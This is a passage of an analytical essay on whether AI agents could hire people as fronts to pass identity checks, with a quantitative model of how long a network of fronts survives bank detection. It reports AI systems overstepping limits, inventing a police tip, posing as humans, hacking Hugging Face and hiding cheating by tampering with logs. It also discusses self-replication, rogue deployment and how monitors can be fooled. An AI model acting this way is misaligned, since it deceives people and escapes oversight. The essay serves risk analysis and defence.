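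Each poster's account number shows how the post reached the site. Employers posted 204 of the jobs through ordinary web pages. Another 52 came through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and 47 came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to outside services. Mehta and Deshkumar call the 99 API and MCP posts "programmatic". Software can also operate a web page, so the number of automated posts may be higher than 99.

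Of the 303 posts, 300 labelled the employer as human. According to the paper, these include all 99 programmatic posts, but it also describes an account called OmegaAI Bot that used the API and had the label "other". Either way, workers could learn almost nothing from the label about who or what was hiring them.

The two researchers separately judged whether each post was a security risk. They disagreed about 24 posts and settled those by discussion. They then sorted the risky posts into six groups:

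| What the employer wanted | Posts | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| New email and other accounts | 8 | $13 |
| Someone to pose as another person at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Phone calls, photographs and other checks | 12 | $10 |
| Social media follows and comments | 5 | $1 |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Sign-ups through referral links | 5 | $4 |

One of the eight account posts looks a lot like mule recruitment. It offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. A Snapchat recruiter promised one of the British mules far more, £1,000 to £2,000. Mehta and Deshkumar treat the post as a clear case of mule recruitment. That is a reasonable guess, but someone collecting new-customer bonuses might have written the same advertisement.

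The five referral posts, all programmatic, offered workers $3 to $5 to register with a cryptocurrency exchange or another financial platform and complete its KYC check. The employer would normally earn a bonus for each new customer. If the workers kept control of their accounts, they were not fronts, even if the sign-ups broke the exchange's rules.

Another post more closely matches the rented identities described earlier. It offered $60 an hour, for an expected 30 hours of work, to a native English speaker who would represent somebody else's professional profile in job interviews and daily team meetings. A related post attracted 72 applications. The $60-an-hour post came through the web pages, so nothing suggests that an AI was behind it.

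The phone calls and photographs grouped as "reconnaissance and verification" are much less alarming than that name suggests. Seven of the twelve posts asked workers to phone a public library, for example to confirm its opening hours. Another asked for photographs of a glacier. The researchers also cite an agent's request for someone to bring a drink to a man in Barcelona at an exact time, which they say had "no apparent human review". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes what seems to be the same post, in which the agent asks for a Pepsi for "my human David". David was the agent's own user, so he presumably knew to expect the delivery.

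Abusive job posts are not new either. Mehta and Deshkumar cite older research that found about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site for hiring people, involved work such as creating accounts in bulk. Their figure for RentAHuman is lower, though the two figures may not measure the same things.

#### Did an AI decide to post the jobs?

There is good evidence that software posted many of the 99 programmatic jobs. The typical gap between programmatic posts was 4 minutes, compared with 34 minutes for posts made through the web pages. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names User, Claude and AnalogLabor. Other accounts reused the same wording or told workers to send their results to a web address that passed them to a program.

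At least one post gave a return address starting with 127.0.0.1, which on any computer refers to the computer itself. A worker who used it would have sent the answer to their own machine. Probably nobody checked the post before it went up. The address also weakens the researchers' description of a "closed-loop" system, because answers sent there could never have come back. Other addresses in the system could have worked.

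None of this shows who chose the jobs. A person can write a short script that posts 20 jobs in quick succession, or tell an assistant to do it. Mehta and Deshkumar themselves separate three possibilities:

- A person uses the API or MCP to automate abuse. They say they observed this directly.
- An agent goes beyond what its user wanted. They call this "partially observed" and say they can't rule out a human operator.
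- An attacker hijacks someone else's agent by hiding instructions in text that it reads. They saw no examples.

The researchers' best candidates for an agent acting on its own are not very strong. An account called Cursor Agent, apparently a coding assistant, posted seven software and design jobs. They say it could have done so without the programmer's knowledge, but they have no evidence that it did. Another agent offered $90 for a robot shell design in a post that included the words "I need a body", which a person could easily have written as a joke. Two other posts offered about $1 million each, and the researchers excluded them as satire.

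Each agent's instructions would show whether its owner had asked it to hire somebody, but the public job posts don't include them. RentAHuman could ask the owners of the 28 programmatic accounts for those instructions and count how many included that request.

#### How many people got work

The 303 posts offered 12,049 places for workers. The paper counts 295 filled places, or 2.4%, but one of its tables gives a fill rate of 0.8%. Nine posts, mostly campaigns for social media followers, accounted for 194 of the 295. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no filled places.

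Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that employers were getting free work by asking applicants to do the task first. One of the two applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the employer never accepted the application or paid. One attempt can't show that the practice was common, and some employers may have closed job posts they no longer needed.

The paper also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. The lower one is probably right, because the figures for the three channels add up to it. Even using that total, there were about 100 applications for every filled place. As with bank mules, finding people who would consider an offer seems to have been easy. But most of them applied for harmless jobs, and the paper doesn't report that anybody handed over a financial account.

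The number of abusive posts is uncertain too. The six groups add up to 35, but two posts may be counted twice, which would leave 33. The researchers also say that seven simple screening rules flagged 51 abusive posts and one harmless one. The share of abusive posts could therefore be from 11% to 17%.

The rules' 98% precision is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers wrote the rules after reading and labelling the same 303 posts they tested them on. To learn how well the rules work, they would have to try them on posts from a later month.

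#### RentAHuman since February

RentAHuman has grown since the study. In December 2026 it advertised more than 787,000 profiles, compared with the 539,000 registered workers it reported in February. It now also sells more specific services, including street advertising, user testing and data collection. Much of the homepage is aimed at human customers, but agents can still connect through the API or MCP, and a customer can let an agent choose the worker.

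The homepage mentions profile verification and holding payments until the customer approves the work, both of which the site already had in February. Profile verification helps an employer judge a worker, but it doesn't help a worker find out whether the employer is a person or what the job is for. The homepage doesn't mention screening of job posts, labels for jobs posted by software, or the number of completed jobs. Without a repeat of Mehta and Deshkumar's count, we can't tell whether abuse has become more or less common as the site has grown.

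### AI-run businesses with human staff

An AI can also direct workers hired by someone else. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It could email Andon Labs for physical help, and people from the company came to restock the shop.

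These workers knew an AI was running the shop, and their real employer had designed the experiment. They did ordinary jobs for a known company, so they were not fronts. The experiment shows that an AI can give people useful instructions, but it doesn't test whether an AI could recruit strangers or keep them working once they became suspicious.

### Agents that use their owners' accounts

Most people who give an AI agent access to an account want help with errands, not to work for the agent. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and extended them in December to those paying $20. They also became available in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

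Meta's Muse similarly lets users connect their bank accounts and other services, then ask it to pay bills, fill in forms or make reservations, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in about six weeks. We don't know how many connected a bank account, and some probably tried Muse only once.

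A person who asks Muse to pay the electricity bill still decides what happens to the money, so the account has no hidden controller. Muse's role is closer to a bookkeeper's than to that of whoever bought the student's login, although both make payments from someone else's account.

If an agent started using a connected account for a purpose its user didn't know about, the user would become an unwitting front without ever having met a recruiter or answered an advertisement. This would require the agent to go beyond its instructions or an attacker to take control of it.

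### Actions that nobody asked for

AI agents do sometimes go beyond their instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
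- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes it as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank. As in the TaskRabbit test, it wrote as if it were human, but here it gave invented evidence to the police.

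Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the permitted test that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models.

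Krook cites examples from other sources. An experimental agent built by Alibaba researchers began mining cryptocurrency during training, although its task didn't call for this. Another agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

These cases are better evidence than the RentAHuman posts of AI systems acting on their own, because in several of them the developers or testers could compare what the model did with what they had asked for. However, none of Anthropic's four kinds of behaviour involved hiring a person. The evidence that agents can hire people is separate from the evidence that they sometimes take actions nobody wanted, and none of the cases here documents an agent deciding by itself to recruit a front.

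It is easier to identify who is responsible when people deliberately use AI for crime. Krook cites Anthropic's discovery in 2025 that Chinese hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with Claude doing most of the work. The hackers decided what happened to the targets and got around the model's safeguards, so a court could easily say who was responsible if the police could catch them.

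### Who is liable when the hired person knows nothing?

Krook, a legal scholar, examines crimes for which the law might hold nobody responsible, focusing mainly on UK law. He begins with a man who poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife, because she didn't know about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and the law holds the person who used them responsible.

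Krook then puts an AI in the husband's place. A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people online to register a company and organise meetings. The argument has four steps:

1. The hired people don't know that the scheme is illegal, so they are innocent agents.
2. The AI agent chose to break the law, but it isn't a legal person and a court can't find that it had criminal intent.
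3. The user asked for something lawful and didn't intend a crime.
4. The developer didn't foresee what the agent would do.

Krook considers five scenarios in which a crime has taken place but there is nobody to convict. Each involves a user, an AI agent, a developer and a hired person, which gives 20 combinations of scenario and party. He finds that the party is clearly liable in one combination and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on facts such as what the person knew.

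This count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which could never be liable under current law, and a conviction needs only one guilty person. In another, a user who may well be guilty has hidden their identity, so the difficulty is finding them, as it is with the controllers of ordinary mules. Krook's argument is strongest when the user is honest, the agent goes beyond its instructions and the hired person doesn't know what is happening.

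Even if no one is criminally liable, British courts can still confiscate the money, and companies can lose their VAT registrations, as the mini umbrella companies did despite their directors' ignorance. These powers would deal with some of the proceeds but do little to deter the next user or developer.

#### Should hired people have to check?

Krook proposes several changes to the law. Developers could face strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, when their agents cause large-scale harm to society. Users could be responsible for a dangerous agent much as keepers are responsible for a dangerous animal. He rejects punishing the AI itself, partly because a user could start a new copy.

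Krook also suggests that people who take work from AI agents may come to have a duty of reasonable care. For example, someone who accepted a huge transfer of money at an agent's request without checking would be negligent. This duty would cover people who suspect something and avoid asking, though he notes that existing law may already treat wilful ignorance as a form of guilt.

One objection is that hired people often can't check. On RentAHuman, 300 of 303 posts listed the employer as human, so workers couldn't tell when the special duty applied. Agents can also split a plan into harmless errands. In one of Krook's examples, different people buy fertiliser, rent storage space and buy tickets to a sports event, and none of them has reason to suspect a terrorist attack. The translator with the fake employer might well have met a standard of reasonable care.

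In his conclusion, Krook also recommends strict liability for users and hired people when a risk is common knowledge. She would be worse off under that rule, because having been careful might not help her. The rule would also remove much of the protection that the innocent-agent principle gives to deceived people.

Mehta and Deshkumar would put more of the burden on companies. They want websites to label jobs posted by software accurately and to limit how many jobs each account can post. They also want the software that connects agents to these sites to require a person's approval before an agent can post a high-risk job. Relying on companies seems fairer than relying on workers, because a site's operator can see every job an employer has posted there, while each worker usually sees only one. Approval would do little against a user who wants the crime to happen, but it could stop an agent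 from hiring people without its user's knowledge, which is where Krook's gap is widest.

Another approach is to make sure someone is always accountable for an agent. Krook describes a proposal by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein to group each user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that could sign contracts, hold money and pay fines. Every action would be traceable to an identified human. Krook thinks this would help but leave gaps. One is that the identified human could be a straw owner, as already happens with ordinary companies.

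## What mule detection rates say about an AI acting through people

Since there is no documented case of an AI agent deciding by itself to recruit a front, nobody can count how many such fronts banks catch. The nearest evidence is about fronts who work for people. An argument from that evidence to AI goes like this:

1. Identity checks test the front, not the controller.
2. Many fronts who work for human controllers go unnoticed.
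3. An AI could recruit and direct fronts about as well as those controllers do, and its fronts would look much the same to a bank.
4. Many of an AI's fronts would therefore go unnoticed too.

It is easy to leave out the claim about the AI's ability, but the conclusion depends on it.

### Does the argument hold?

The claim about identity checks is sound for onboarding. The student's passport and face would have given the same result if the buyer of her login had been a program. The law also has a gap, because it defines a beneficial owner as a human being. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of AI agents that make payments, points out that KYC rules assume human account holders. When an agent runs an account, the customer could be the person who deployed it or the company that supplies the model. The review recommends that the deployer pass the KYC check and that the company running the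 infrastructure monitor the payments, which would work if the deployer comes forward.

After onboarding, the claim is weaker because banks then look at how customers use their accounts, and the controller decides much of that. Detection rates for human-run mules apply to an AI only if it would use the accounts in a similar way.

Many fronts go unnoticed. The 194,084 mules that British firms removed had all been accepted as customers, and some of the accounts that CYBERA tracked were still active a month later. But nobody knows how many mules the banks never found, so the share that goes unnoticed is unknown. An AI could probably get some fronts accepted and keep some of them for months, but the evidence doesn't show that most would last.

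The evidence on whether an AI could manage fronts is mixed. Agents can post jobs, as they do on RentAHuman, and they can lie to strangers. In the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test described earlier, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs across several models (AISI, *Incident Report*). *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reports that models from two companies adopted fake identities and deceived people on their own.

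Keeping a front for months is harder than deceiving someone briefly, as a recruiter does with a first message, because the controller has to pay on time, answer awkward questions and notice when the front is getting nervous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in early 2026 that agents were much weaker at this sort of thing than at software work. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries among their weaknesses. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a transcript from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs. Four days isn't long to start a business, though, and newer models may do better.

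An incident a few months later makes the stealth finding look dated. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports these figures from testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Chris Painter, the president of METR. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating, including by interfering with logs.

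So agents can coordinate in large numbers and conceal what they are doing for at least a few days. But their accomplices were other agents, whereas a hired person can get worried, ask a parent for advice and phone the police, as one of the British mules did.

### Why banks might miss more of an AI's fronts

Much of the detection described earlier, including India's Suspect Registry, starts with a victim's complaint. An AI that earns its money lawfully might leave no victim. If an agent does freelance programming in a front's name and the clients get working software, nobody has lost anything, so nobody complains to a bank.

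People who control mules move money out quickly because victims complain. Without a victim, the controller could also leave the money in the account for weeks, and the account would look like an ordinary freelancer's.

An AI would need income to do this, and paid programming is a plausible source. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which analyses AI systems that pay for their own operation, cites a 2025 test in which one of the best agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. It also cites an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. But both examples are old for this field. By spring 2026, METR was reporting that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check.

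Income isn't profit, though. Qu and colleagues write the condition for an agent to pay its own way as:

expected revenue ≥ cost of running the model + outside tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + failed attempts

An AI that works through people also has to pay its fronts, and it loses money when a front steals it or a bank freezes the account. Suppose a front's account receives $1,000 a month and the front keeps $200 as pay. If the AI loses the remaining $800 once every eight months, that averages $100 a month and leaves $700 a month to cover its computing costs. Many businesses could bear such costs, so these alone wouldn't make fronts uneconomic.

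Lawful earnings still leave records. A front whose name is on ten jobs may get a tax bill for all of them, as some victims in the North Korean cases did. HMRC found the mini umbrella companies by comparing addresses, without waiting for a victim to report them. An AI with no victims would avoid one important way of finding fronts, but its fronts could still be found in other ways.

#### When honest customers also use agents

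Authorised agents such as Dots and Muse are making it normal for software to use a person's account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes several products that let agents make purchases through ordinary bank accounts and payment networks. As more customers use such agents, signs that a machine is operating an account will become less useful to banks for detecting mules.

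In an invented example, a bank has a million accounts, and a hidden AI controls 50 of them. The bank's software flags every account that a program is using. If 100 honest customers also use AI agents, the software flags 150 accounts, and a third of them are fronts for the hidden AI. If 100,000 honest customers use agents, it flags 100,050 accounts, and only 0.05% of them are fronts. The flag is then almost useless for finding the hidden AI, even though the software still detects every account that a program is using.

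One response is to make agents identify themselves. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a "Know Your Agent" check. Before dealing with an agent, a firm would find out:

- who owns or operates it, and which legal person ultimately stands behind it
- which model or software version it uses
- which accounts it can use, and how much money it can move
- what logs it produces
- how someone can revoke its authority

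The firm would also have to keep monitoring, because agents update and change their tools. This would help a bank separate declared agents from undeclared ones, which could bring the 100,050 flags down to a manageable number. But it has the same weakness as KYC. A front can register as the operator, so the firm would still have to identify the beneficial owner who ultimately stands behind the agent.

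#### Cryptocurrency and the number of fronts

An AI might also need fewer fronts than a human fraudster. Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can control it, so an AI agent can use a wallet without passing an identity check. Marino and Juels explain that know-your-customer (KYC) rules apply mainly at exchanges and other points where cryptocurrency is traded for ordinary money or goods. Qu and colleagues note that some AI and cloud computing services already accept cryptocurrency. An agent that earned and spent cryptocurrency would need people only for what it couldn't buy directly.

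Cryptocurrency does have some controls, however. Payments on most blockchains are public, even if the names behind them aren't, and the issuers of some digital currencies can freeze funds. Agents also make obvious mistakes with money. Marino and Juels describe an agent that sent somebody tokens worth $450,000 instead of a tip of about $100.

### Why an AI's fronts might be easier to find

A front can keep the money or go to the police, and neither an AI nor a human criminal can take the front to court. Human criminals often have other leverage, since many recruiters are friends, relatives or partners of the mule, and some controllers use violence. An AI has no real friendships to draw on, and it would need to hire somebody to threaten a front in person.

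A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out when certain conditions are met, could replace part of what a court does. Marino and Juels say that it can effectively guarantee payment for delivered work. This might reassure a front who doubts that an anonymous employer will pay, especially as several of the British mules never got what their recruiters had promised. But the contract protects only the money inside it. If $5,000 arrives in a front's bank account, the bank will follow the front's instructions, and the smart contract can't take the money back.

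Large sums are also harder for the AI to hide. A freelancer can keep $5,000 in an account without attracting attention, but a balance of $500,000 would raise questions about where the money came from. The AI can avoid those questions by splitting the money among 100 fronts, but any of those 100 people might talk. Buying large amounts of computing could also attract attention, since the seller has to bill somebody and can see how much the customer uses. There seem to be no published figures on how often such purchases lead to an enquiry.

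#### Logs at AI companies

A human controller may leave behind only a username and a prepaid phone. If an AI runs on a company's service, the company may have a record of every message the AI sent to every front, and the reasoning that preceded it. Investigators who discover one front could then use those records to find all the others.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, have already used this kind of access for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack.

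A METR test at Anthropic shows why it matters whether monitors can read an AI's reasoning. A METR researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. An AI's written reasoning is the equivalent of those notes, and METR found that the most advanced models still needed it for hard tasks.

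Logs don't help until somebody looks at them, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face were active for days. Logs may also become harder to read. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, told senators that people already couldn't fully understand some of one OpenAI model's reasoning in 2025. And if an AI runs a copy of itself on a machine it controls, no company is keeping logs.

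#### How hard people would look

The authorities would pursue a suspected rogue AI much harder than an ordinary mule's controller. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring. The Hugging Face hack led to a lawsuit and the Senate hearing. By contrast, few of Singapore's mule investigations led to a prosecution before the country changed its law.

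But in both AI incidents, the organisation that investigated had launched the agents itself, so it knew from the start that it was looking for an AI and could switch the agents off. A bank that found a paid front would see an ordinary mule, close the account and investigate no further. The front might not know who the employer was either. The extra effort would begin only once somebody suspected an AI, and they would have little reason to if the AI acted through people.

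### A simple model of a network of fronts

These considerations pull in opposite directions, and a simple model helps to show which of them matter most. Assume that banks discover a front after eight months on average, and that the chance of discovery is the same every month. The chance that one front lasts *t* months is then:

e^(−t ÷ 8)

For twelve months this is e^(−1.5), or 22%. A single front therefore has roughly a one in five chance of lasting a year.

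Suppose an AI has 100 fronts whose chances of discovery are independent, and it replaces each one it loses. It will lose an average of 12.5 a month. The chance of losing none in the first month is e^(−12.5), or about 1 in 270,000. The AI should therefore expect to lose some fronts almost immediately, and its survival depends on what investigators learn from each one they discover.

Suppose that each discovery has a 1% chance of exposing the whole network. With about 150 discoveries in a year, the chance that none of them exposes it is e^(−150 × 0.01), or e^(−1.5), which is again 22%. The two results match only because the numbers happen to give 100 fronts with a 1% chance each the same risk as one front with a 100% chance.

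Nobody has measured this 1%, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance that a discovery exposes the network | 10 fronts last a year | 100 fronts last a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 93% | 47% |
| 1% | 86% | 22% |
| 2% | 74% | 5% |
| 5% | 47% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 22% | Less than 1 in a million |

Halving the number of fronts helps the network as much as halving each front's chance of exposure. An AI that needs only ten people, perhaps because it keeps most of its money in cryptocurrency, is in a much stronger position than one that needs a hundred.

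#### What real networks suggest about the 1%

The European police operation in 2023 identified one recruiter for every 23 mules. If each discovered front had a 1 in 23 chance of exposing the network, a network of 100 fronts would have only about a 0.1% chance of lasting a year. That probably understates the controller's chances, because identifying a recruiter often doesn't expose the person in charge.

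Your Mule Cashout, however, ran for seven years with more than 15,000 recruits. If banks discovered just 1,000 of them and each discovery had a 1% chance of ending the operation, its chance of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 23,000. The true chance per discovery must have been far lower than 1%, at least for that organisation. We know about it partly because it grew so large, and operations that grow that large may be unusually hard to trace.

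The organisation's history also shows that exposing a controller doesn't necessarily stop them. One of its principals pleaded guilty nearly ten years after his indictment. North Korea's worker schemes are well known but continue because the people in charge are beyond the reach of American courts. For an AI, being out of reach would mean running on computers that the people who want to stop it can't switch off.

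#### Where the model is too simple

The eight-month figure is the weakest input. As explained earlier, it probably measures the time before muling starts, not the time banks take to detect it. Even if it did measure detection time, it would cover only the mules banks eventually catch.

Suppose banks never catch half of all fronts and find the other half after eight months on average. One front would then have a 61% chance of lasting a year, instead of 22%. The network of 100 would lose about 53 fronts in a year instead of 150. Losses fall by more than half because, as the AI replaces the fronts it loses, a growing share of its network consists of fronts that banks never catch. With the 1% chance of exposure per lost front, the AI would have a 59% chance of surviving the year.

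Assuming that fronts are independent favours the AI, because shared details can link one front to another. Christina Chapman's laptops were all at one address, and the organisers of the mini umbrella companies bought phone numbers in consecutive blocks. An AI that runs 100 fronts will probably reuse something too, such as the wording of its advertisements, a payment method or the computers it works from.

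Investigators also learn from each case. Suppose the first discovery has a 0.1% chance of exposing the network, the second has a 0.2% chance, and so on. The chance that the network has been exposed would then reach about 50% by the 37th discovery, after about three months. If an AI's fronts have anything in common, a large network will probably last a much shorter time than the 22% suggests.

### METR's work on AI outside human control

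People worried that an AI could support itself before today's agents existed. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested early agents for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means getting resources, copying themselves and adapting to new problems. They worked on the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR.

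In November 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Copying matters because nobody can contain such an agent at a single point. Somebody has to disable every copy, since any that survives and still has money can buy more computing and start again.

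A bank account, a company or a contract usually needs a person's name. An AI able to hire people as fronts could get past one of the obstacles to acquiring resources.

Qu and colleagues argue that a family of copies persists if it creates new ones faster than people take the old ones down. The same condition applies to fronts. An AI that loses 12.5 fronts a month needs to recruit 12.5 a month, which looks feasible given that RentAHuman had about 100 applications for every filled place. But the AI can replace every front it loses and still fail if one of them leads investigators to a wallet or server that the whole network shares. In the model above, exposure of the whole network decided the outcome.

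#### What METR found in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR then considered what the agents could do, whether they might try to start one, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

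METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks often deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This is somewhat reassuring about fronts, because a network of them takes months to build. It is less reassuring if an agent's task is to earn money for months, because the agent could then see hiring people as a way to finish it.

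METR disclosed that companies could drop out of the exercise without anyone knowing, and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It says it stands by its conclusions.

The assessment also covers a different situation from the model's. Inside an AI company, an agent already has computing power and doesn't need anybody's passport, but its activity is logged and staff can switch it off. Outside, it has to pay for computing power and may need people to get it, but fewer people are watching. METR's finding that agents couldn't withstand a determined investigation probably applies in both places, though an outside investigator would first have to know there was an AI to look for.

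METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The Hugging Face hack in the summer fits that forecast, so we should treat the March finding as out of date on what agents can do. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems had already broken out of the places meant to contain them and into others, but that full escape was still hypothetical.

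### Self-replication tests and identity checks

Getting past an identity check is only one step an AI would need to take to copy itself onto new machines. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, divides self-replication into four parts: getting resources, stealing the model's files, installing them on a new computer, and keeping the copy running. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at least half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. The tests scored these skills separately, so they didn't show that a model could do everything in sequence.

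Identity checks are an obstacle for software acting on its own. Qu and colleagues say that agents have significant difficulty using ordinary banks because the agents have no legal identity as a person, so they expect self-supporting agents to rely on cryptocurrency.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested another way round the problem, which was to have agents break into a computer instead of renting one. Each agent had to find a weakness in a website, steal a password, take over the server and install a working copy of an AI model on it. The researchers told the agents to do this, so the results measure their ability, not their inclination.

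| Model | Released | Working copies, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy themselves because the companies that make them keep the files. These models instead installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which anyone can download. Smaller Qwen models did copy themselves, and the most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, did so in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse.

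Refusals affect these figures. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs.

In another experiment, the researchers gave one instruction to a Qwen model on a server in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help. The servers had simple weaknesses and no additional defences, so real targets would usually be harder.

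The researchers had rented the servers in these experiments, so no agent had to pass an identity check. The results don't show whether an AI could open an account with a bank or a cloud company, but they suggest that it might not always need to. An AI that can take over computers needs fewer fronts to get computing power. However, the owner of a hacked server can notice and shut it down, and hacking a server doesn't give the AI a bank account or a company.

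The tests also leave out the method human controllers use, which is to find someone who can pass the check honestly. If the AI can't hire anyone, its failure shows only that software can't pass as a person, and if a researcher plays an obedient helper, the AI is almost certain to succeed. A fairer test would let an AI try to recruit volunteers who know they are in an experiment about fraud but not which requests come from the AI. They would be free to refuse a request, ask questions about it or report it to a mock bank. Researchers could then measure how many accounts the AI obtained, how long it kept them, and how often one volunteer's report led the bank to the others. The last figure would replace the 1% in the model.
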